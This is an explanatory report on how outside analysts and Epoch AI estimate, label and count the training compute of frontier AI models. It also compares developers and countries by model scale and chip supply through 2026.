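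### Guessing from prices and chip stocks

Analysts can also estimate training compute, less directly, from the price a developer charges for access to a model. Running a model costs more when it has more active parameters, so an analyst who assumes a profit margin and a level of chip utilization can guess the number of parameters from the price. The analyst then estimates the number of training tokens from an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters, and uses the 6ND formula to calculate training compute.

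Vladimir Nesov's estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 series show how much depends on the assumptions. In a reply to backslashN, he said he had earlier guessed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 3.0×10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's December statement, he moved to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3×10^25 FLOP. To reconcile the smaller model with the same prices, he lowered his assumption about how efficiently Anthropic's chips serve users from 60–70% to perhaps 40%.

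The same prices were compatible with two compute estimates that differed by a factor of four, partly because the parameter count enters the calculation twice. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a larger model also gets more data, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Nesov's first parameter estimate was 44% higher than his second, and that difference alone doubles the compute estimate.

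A model's speed is a similar clue to its size. Chips have to read the active parameters from memory as the model produces text, so a fast model is probably small. But a developer can also speed up a large model, at a higher cost, by spreading it over more chips or giving each chip fewer users. Speed is therefore better evidence for an upper limit on size than for a particular size.

Estimates based on a developer's chip supply are even less precise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, such a run would occupy about 290,000 H100s for 100 days. The analysis adds that 10^27 is roughly what the long-term trend would predict, but that its author found no reliable compute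 estimates for recent models. The match with the trend is weak support for the guess, because the trend only describes what large runs have typically used.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. That share covers research, training and answering users' questions, so an outsider who knows the total still has to guess how much went into a single model. The number of chips a company has can rule out a claim that a small company trained an enormous model, but it can only show that a large company could have done so.

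### What Epoch AI's confidence labels mean

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, mixes direct calculations with all these kinds of inference. Epoch AI assigns each of the 33 models one of three confidence labels.

| Label | Models | Typical evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Parameters and tokens, a reported total, or detailed hardware information | Llama 3.1 405B, Inflection-2, Grok-3 |
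| Low-precision | 14 | Benchmark scores, training cost, or second-hand hardware reports | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 |
| Speculative | 10 | Comparisons with other models and the developer's resources | Claude Opus 4, o1, Veo 2 |

The precision labels on the list have no numerical margin of error and don't follow strictly from the estimation method. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of Aramco's Metabrain from parameters and dataset size, the usual basis for a high-precision label, but marked it low-precision. It marked Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth high-precision while the model was still in training and the estimate was preliminary. The labels are best read as Epoch AI's judgement of how much to trust its inputs.

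Eight of the ten speculative entries, all for OpenAI or Google models, have no compute figure, only an argument that the model probably exceeded the threshold. None of the list's 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision label. The nine models with that label come from companies such as Meta, NVIDIA, xAI and ByteDance. Keeping only the high-precision entries therefore removes three of the most important developers, and a comparison between companies that includes them relies partly on guesses.

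Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is hard to reconcile with its other statements. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, three times its figure for GPT-4. Yet its note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models of a scale that Opus 4 might match, and it puts Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, seven times its figure for GPT-4.5. If the two runs were of similar size, at least one of these figures is far off. The error is more likely to be in the GPT-4.5 figure, which was imputed from benchmark scores, since Epoch AI had direct evidence about Grok-3's hardware. The imputed figure could be too low because a much larger run might have added only a few points near the top of the older benchmarks. It could also be too high because of the efficiency problem that made Epoch AI leave out Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without a figure from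 OpenAI, it is hard to tell which error is larger.

### Anthropic's statements as a test

Anthropic has commented on its training compute twice, which makes its models a rare chance to check the outside estimates.

The earlier comment concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic contacted him after he published an article. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog in March, Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger.

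Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4×10^25 agrees with this, but the agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because Epoch AI derived it from Anthropic's comments about cost. Its range for the model is 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26, and the top of that range is the number Anthropic denied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better test because Epoch AI could compare an estimate from benchmark scores with Amodei's remark about the budget.

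In December 2026, Sam McCandlish put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. His statement covers far more models but is harder to use. IT之家 attributes the same figure to a post his colleague Jared Kaplan published the same day. According to backslashN, McCandlish's account on X clarified that the figure includes post-training. If it had covered only pretraining, a great deal of reinforcement learning could have come on top.

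Neither man named the exceptions. Nesov thought they might include Mythos and Fable, and that Opus 5.5 was probably another. If he is right, the statement doesn't contradict Greenblatt's figure of 10^27 for Mythos, and outsiders can learn little from it about Anthropic's largest runs. "Most" refers to the number of models, and a developer can release several small and medium models for every large one, so the statement can be true even if it doesn't apply to the largest models.

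The statement also doesn't directly test Epoch AI's figure of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4, because that model came out in 2025. The speculative estimate had a wide range, from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, and half of that range lies below 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. If later and stronger Opus models needed less than 10^26, the lower half looks more likely. But a later model can be better even if it was trained with less compute, so this favors a lower figure without refuting the estimate.

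Nesov made the largest cut to his own estimate of 3×10^26 for the Opus 4 series, reducing it by about three-quarters. McCandlish had said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. Estimates imputed from less efficient models and guesses based on chip stocks both tend to be too high.

Anthropic's statement is more credible because McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure had a competitive downside, as IT之家 reports, and concluded from the statement that more of Anthropic's own models should fall under regulation. But saying that its models need less compute than outsiders think also flatters the company, and Anthropic gave no figures for individual models that an outsider could check against prices or hardware. McCandlish also said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, while conceding that it couldn't see their data.

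If that belief is correct, it creates a lasting problem for imputation. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's method would need equally efficient reference models whose compute is public. The developers with the best algorithms are the least likely to publish their compute, so a curve built from other developers' models would keep overestimating it.

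### Are developers disclosing more?

Epoch AI's list has less evidence about training compute for newer models. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had second-hand reports about the hardware. It estimated GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from benchmark scores, and gave no figure for GPT-4.1, o1 and o3. Among Google's models, it had some hardware details for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, imputed a figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and gave none for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Secrecy is only part of the reason, because estimating compute from benchmark scores, which had worked for earlier models, doesn't work for reasoning models.

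In late 2026, the two leading American developers began to publish other measurements they had previously kept private. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and measures of how much AI research its models perform and how well people oversee AI agents. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the pretraining losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, even though this would give competitors a clearer picture. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". The exchange was about whether pretraining loss could serve as a basis for slowing AI development.

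These releases are of limited help to an outside estimator. OpenAI's losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, while Anthropic's fall from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the two scales aren't comparable. Even within one company, a lower loss can come from more compute, better data or a better algorithm. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, is consistent with a much larger training run but isn't enough to estimate how much larger.

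Compute allocation is closer to what an estimator needs, because it helps show how much of a company's chip stock could have gone into training, though the compute used in a particular run would be more useful. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and monitor metrics like those in its September post. If those metrics included training compute, someone not employed by Anthropic could check a claim like McCandlish's without the company publishing figures for every model.

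## How do trackers decide what to record and count?

A count like "33 models have passed 10^25 FLOP" depends on how well trackers estimated each model's compute, which models they looked for, and whether they treated two related releases as one model or two. Other researchers and governments rely on Epoch AI's database, so Epoch has made many of these choices for them.

### From 15 systems to 3,731

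OpenAI started the record in 2018 with *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of 15 systems better known as *AI and Compute*. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote it, chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and in most cases they checked with the people who had built the system. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, they got 4.7×10^17 FLOP by counting operations and 5.0×10^17 FLOP from its developers' remark that training had taken two graphics cards five to six days.

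The estimated growth rate depends on which systems are included. Amodei and Hernandez, at OpenAI, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems and found that compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also separated out a group of unusually large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. They thought OpenAI's sample had too few systems to tell the two groups apart. But they had picked the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

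Epoch AI's database grew out of that dataset, which already included parts of three smaller trackers. The database held over 3,000 models in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and 3,731 by late November 2026, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields.

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses Epoch AI's database to compare countries. For 2025, Stanford HAI (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. Agreement between two reports that rely on Epoch AI's data is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists consultations with the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the companies whose models Epoch AI tracks also pay it for other work. For example, OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark and xAI an evaluation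 of Grok 4. Epoch AI discloses its clients and conflicts of interest.

### Notable, frontier and large-scale models

A model can enter the database if reliable documentation shows that it exists, if it learns from data, and if someone has trained it. Epoch AI then applies labels, and a model can have more than one.

| Label | Rule | Models in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Documented, able to learn, actually trained | 3,731 |
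| Notable | Meets at least one test of importance | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Trained, or possibly trained, with at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 |
| Frontier | Among the largest by training compute at release | 138 |

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the criteria for a "notable" model. A model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations or over a million monthly users, if it was the best of its time at some task, or if it is historically important. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. If the most expensive model had cost $500 million, a new one would need to cost more than $5 million. A 10^23 FLOP run can cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a model trained with that much compute usually has to qualify in some other way. Epoch AI's staff can also add models at their discretion.

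The citation test has two versions, with thresholds of 1,000 and 5,000 citations. Epoch AI's main data page still gave the lower threshold in October 2026. A paper with 2,000 citations and no other claim to importance would meet only the lower one.

The definition of "frontier" has changed more than once. In January 2025, Epoch AI defined it as the top five models by training compute at the time of release. By September 2025 the cut-off was the top ten, and Epoch AI was still using ten in July 2026. In October it was five again, and the count of 138 is also based on a cut-off of five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has only one entry on the subject, from May 2025, which mentions a clarification but gives no number.

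Going by compute estimates, Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, could be a frontier model under the top-ten rule but not under the top-five rule. Epoch AI estimates its compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and five models already released by then have higher estimates: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. A wider cut-off also brings in smaller models, so it lowers the group's average compute even if nobody has trained anything new.

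Sevilla and colleagues used "large-scale" for models trained with far more compute than others of their time, but Epoch AI now uses a fixed line at 10^23 FLOP. Some models are probably above that line but have no compute figure, which makes them hard to count. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts 127 known models and 94 unconfirmed ones as of October 2024, but further down the page it lists all 221 as models "with known compute". The 521 in the table also includes uncertain cases, so 221 is the closer match. Comparing those two totals gives growth by a factor of about 2.4 in two years, while comparing 521 with 127 would suggest that the number of large-scale models quadrupled.

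Counts can disagree even for earlier years. For 2020, Rahman and colleagues gave 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in their summary but two in the body of their report, and Epoch AI later gave five. Mixing annual counts with running totals may explain some of the differences, but it would not explain the 11, because Rahman and colleagues name only four such models up to and including GPT-3.

### The search for models above 10^25 FLOP

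Epoch AI built its list of models above 10^25 FLOP by starting with the companies that had enough chips to train one. It reviewed every recent release from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers in its database. Anthropic was not among the seven, although several of its models ended up on the list.

To find models from less obvious developers, Epoch AI searched benchmark results and public leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It took GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra as examples of models above 10^25 FLOP, and any model that matched or beat the lowest score among them became a candidate.

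Epoch AI used a lower threshold for two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, CompassRank and CompassArena. It examined every model on them that scored above models known to have been trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. It then estimated each candidate's compute.

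Searching by score finds strong models, which are not always the ones that took the most compute. As algorithms improve, more models will pass GPT-4's old scores with less than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI has to exclude them when it estimates their compute. A large run that produced a poor model could be missing from the leaderboards. Epoch AI would probably still find the model in company announcements if one of the seven companies released it, but would be more likely to miss it if it came from a well-funded organization that nobody was watching.

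For video generators, Epoch AI compared each leading service with Meta's Movie Gen, partly by user preference. It left out those released within a year of Movie Gen that performed worse. It also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above the threshold and found none.

For the longer 10^23 list, Rahman and colleagues searched more widely, running keyword searches in 15 languages besides English and reading the top 100 results for each keyword. Searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models they had not known about. Scholarly searches added no new models. They sometimes could not tell whether a product had its own model. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, for instance, might have been running on a model from OpenAI.

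Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22, including the video generators Kling and Seedance, that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. For some of these, the range of plausible values included the threshold. For others, Epoch had no estimate, but the models ranked high on leaderboards and their developers had enough resources to reach the threshold.

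Some of the 33 may not belong in the count either, so it should not be read as "at least 33, and perhaps 55". Of the 25 that have a compute figure, nine are below 2×10^25. If all the estimates were twice the true values, those nine would fall below 10^25. Epoch AI labels five of the nine estimates low-precision, and a twofold error is ordinary for an estimate based on test scores.

### What counts as one model?

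Epoch AI includes the compute of the pretrained model when it records the total for a model built on top of it. Even a brief fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B therefore produces another model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Counting every such model would make the tally meaningless, so Epoch AI does not list variants and fine-tunes of the same base model separately. It also expected regulators applying the EU's AI Act not to count most fine-tunes as separate models.

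Epoch AI stated the rule more precisely in its May 2025 projections, which count distinct training runs. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one model. Epoch AI acknowledged that some post-trained models could be important in their own right, and that a law might count each deployed version.

The list of 33 does not clearly follow this rule. It has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and Epoch AI included o1 and o3 because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, o1 and o3, like R1, should not have their own entries. If OpenAI built both on one new base model, they should share an entry. Separate entries are correct only if each came from its own new training run, and Epoch AI gives no evidence of that.

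Later evidence makes the entry for o1 look more doubtful. The pretraining losses that became public in late 2026 were almost equal for GPT-4o and o1, as one would expect if they shared a base model, although two separate runs could also end at similar losses.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 Turbo came from a new training run or from further training of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 2.2×10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo, but it inferred the Turbo figure from benchmark scores that either method could have produced. The same question arises for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are both on the list and had nearly the same pretraining loss.

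If GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all share a pretraining run with another entry, the count falls from 33 to 29. The 22 borderline models could change the count by more. These four models may have their own entries because of how Epoch AI runs its wider database, where it prefers the version of a model that used the most compute but also includes other versions that are notable in their own right, as o1 surely is. That is a sensible way to catalogue important models, but it does not give a count of training runs.

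### What the counts miss

Epoch AI can count only models that it knows about. Its list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but not released, but it omits models that companies use internally and never mention. Rahman and colleagues said they did not know how many such models existed. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period usually become public. This is plausible for companies that sell access to their models, but it is hard to check because a secret model would go unnoticed until someone revealed it.

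Totals for recent years tend to be too low at first because models take time to enter the record. Developers often finish training months before a release, and Epoch AI then needs to find the model. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but lesser-known ones can take months. Stanford HAI reported that releases of notable models fell in 2025 in all major regions, and noted that Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models. Some of that fall may disappear as Epoch AI adds more models from 2025.

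Coverage is much thinner below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. A study based on the notable models alone would have missed more than half of them. This gap may widen, because Epoch AI said in January 2026 that it would place "less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for specialized fields such as audio generation. In June 2026, the database had only 215 models from before 2010.

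Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38%) had a compute figure in November 2026. Those without one include some of the largest, since Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* found that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

The list of 33 is also out of date. In late November 2026, it still contained no model released after mid-2025 and listed Llama 4 Behemoth as in training. It omitted even Grok 4, the largest training run on public record. In 2024, developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 FLOP. At that pace, they would have announced about 34 more in the 17 months after June 2025, which is more than the list contains.

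The main database is a better source for a current number, and Epoch AI updates the downloadable version daily. But selecting every row above 10^25 FLOP would not reproduce the method behind the list. It would leave out models with no compute figure, and eight of the 33 have none. It could also count fine-tuned models that inherit their compute from a base model. A careful count would use the "Base model" column to remove the fine-tuned models, then add, by judgement, models whose developers have published too little for an estimate.

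## Who has trained the largest models?

As of mid-2025, the two largest models in Epoch AI's records were xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4. OpenAI had trained the most models above 10^25 FLOP, and American companies had trained about four-fifths of the models on Epoch AI's list above that threshold. Public estimates for 2026 models are scarce and speculative.

### The record runs

| Date | Model | Developer | Training compute | Confidence |
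|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | above 10^23 FLOP | threshold only |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | about 3×10^23 FLOP | high |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | low-precision |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0×10^25 FLOP | low-precision |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 FLOP | high-precision |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | about 5×10^26 FLOP | no label given |

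The GPT-3 figure comes from applying the 6ND formula to 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. The other language-model figures are from Epoch AI. The table omits the record-setting runs between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 itself may not have set a record, because both Go systems were above 10^23 FLOP three years earlier, and AlphaGo Zero would have matched GPT-3 if it used 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

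On these figures, Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record among models with compute estimates for 14 months, until Grok-3 raised it by a factor of nine. The long pause may be partly due to errors in the estimates. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a forum post that works out model sizes from the hardware of each year, implies that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o with about 1.8×10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the figure Epoch AI imputed. If Nesov is right, OpenAI passed 10^26 nine months before xAI did, and Grok-3 raised the record by a factor of less than three.

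The 9% difference in estimated training compute between Grok-3 and Grok 4 is too small to show which model used more, because even the estimates that Epoch AI grades "Confident" in its main database are accurate only to within a factor of three. xAI trained both models, so it holds the record either way.

Grok 4's scale did not give xAI a clear lead in capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

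### Which developers have passed 10^25?

Twelve developers appear on Epoch AI's list of 33 models, which stops in mid-2025.

| Developer | Country | Models | Largest estimate on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4×10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0×10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5×10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6×10^26 (Grok-3) |
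| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2×10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary) |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6×10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1×10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0×10^25 (both models) |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5×10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 | 1.8×10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1×10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1×10^25 (Metabrain) |

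Adding up compute gives a different picture from counting models. The 25 models with a compute figure total about 1.24×10^27 FLOP, and Grok-3 alone accounts for 37% of that. OpenAI's eight entries stand out less by this measure, although the total excludes four of its models and four of Google's that have no figure. Among the models with figures, only Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26 FLOP. A model without a figure, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also be above that level.

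The list has 26 American models, four Chinese, two French and one Saudi, counting Google DeepMind as American although its head office is in London. Four of the seven non-American models have estimates of 1.2×10^25 or less, so if Epoch AI's figures were a quarter too high, only three of the seven would remain on the list.

China's share of large models shrinks as the compute threshold rises. By September 2025, Chinese developers had trained a quarter of the known models above 10^23 FLOP, and American developers more than half. Epoch AI found that the Chinese share had been growing. The European Union had 45 such models and the United Kingdom 41. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Chinese share falls to about an eighth, and above 10^26 there are no known Chinese models. GLM-4-Plus has the highest estimated training compute of any known Chinese model, at one-thirteenth of the estimate for Grok-3.

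### Who has the chips for a larger run?

A company's stock of chips limits what it could train. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total chips that five frontier developers were using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the amount of hardware with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as one NVIDIA H100. The last column below adds a calculation of how large a training run would be if it used a fifth of the developer's chips for 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

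| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | A fifth of the chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.2×10^27 FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.1×10^27 FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 8×10^26 FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7×10^26 FLOP |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4×10^26 FLOP |

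SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since its merger into SpaceX, had the fewest chips of the five developers but trained the largest known model, Grok 4. A run that size needs about 146,000 H100s for 100 days, which is almost a quarter of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 but only 8% of OpenAI's. All five developers therefore had enough chips by then to match the record. Whether they did depends on their priorities, and outsiders may not know unless the developers disclose it.

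A single training run may use less than a fifth of a developer's compute. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research and development. Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The chip estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it used had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips using the mix of chips NVIDIA was selling and the power each type draws. As a check, it also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, which gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the power figures.

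The Anthropic figure relies heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate is weaker evidence, and this one fits poorly with reports that Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error, but it also found supporting evidence in Indiana, where Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, at a campus it built for Anthropic.

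Google and Meta own far more chips than their frontier laboratories use. Google had about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest goes to uses such as recommendation systems. To train a much larger model, Google could move chips to DeepMind more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could rent more.

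The ranking has probably changed since. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI found that this spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

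### Why have Chinese runs been smaller?

Most of the world's AI chips go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips China makes itself. American export controls keep NVIDIA's best chips out of China, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill the gap.

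Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. It opened its first AI building in June 2025 with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s and reached 81,000 in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

Epoch AI had no official figures for the site, so it worked from satellite images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power they could use. This gave 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. Estimates based on the site's electrical substation and backup generators were 304 and 230 megawatts, so the power estimate is unlikely to be far off. The researchers used Huawei's sales to estimate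 that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. These numbers are less certain, because sales figures don't show where Huawei installed the chips.

Chinese AI computing seems to be limited by memory rather than electricity. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. The 2028 figure combines two separate Epoch AI estimates: NVIDIA will have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing speed from each gigabyte. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of electricity for computing per H100-equivalent, while NVIDIA's GB200 needs about 0.8, so a Chinese center would do about 40% of the work of a GB200 center with the same electricity supply, but China can build more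 power stations.

Even so, Horinger is large enough for a record Chinese run. If all its chips worked on one model for 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 2.8×10^26 FLOP, a little over half of Grok 4's total. They might not reach 40%, because the software for Chinese chips is poorly documented and prone to bugs. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

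Chinese developers have obtained many Western chips despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total. Developers also rent chips located in other countries, and these chips do not appear in import records. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, one million of them through foreign cloud services.

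Estimates of the total vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million in two independent attempts, but still claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

Any of these totals is larger than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so China as a whole has enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The shortage matters mainly because the chips are divided among many companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hold large stockpiles, while smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have less hardware and no profitable business to pay for more. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

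In late 2026, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad by tightening its leasing rules. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu delayed its releases.

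The Institute for Progress put the American advantage over China in training compute at about 16 to 1, but estimated that Chinese models lag in quality by only about six and a half months. If record runs grow fivefold a year, a 16-fold gap equals 21 months of growth, so Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference in other ways. The institute attributes this mainly to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

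### The largest Chinese models of 2026

Chinese developers usually announce the size of their models in total parameters, which is a poor measure of training compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model of that name has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model at its release. The largest Chinese models before it, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

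Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. If the experts are equally large and hold nearly all the parameters, about 50 billion parameters are active, plus those in the parts of the network that every token passes through. Moonshot's announcement does not give the number of training tokens. If Moonshot used 30 trillion, about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND formula gives 9×10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 with 50 billion active parameters would take more than 300 trillion tokens. This rough calculation suggests that Kimi K3 may be closer to the European threshold of 10^25 than to 10^26. Nesov thinks that a shortage of pretraining compute is a plausible reason why Chinese models have so few active parameters.

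Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C and ran at 30% of their peak speed, they could have performed just under 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The actual run may have been much smaller, since the claim doesn't include how long the chips were in use.

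### What is known about the American models of 2026?

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's newer model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The index measures capability, so these scores can't establish whether either model took more compute to train than Grok 4.

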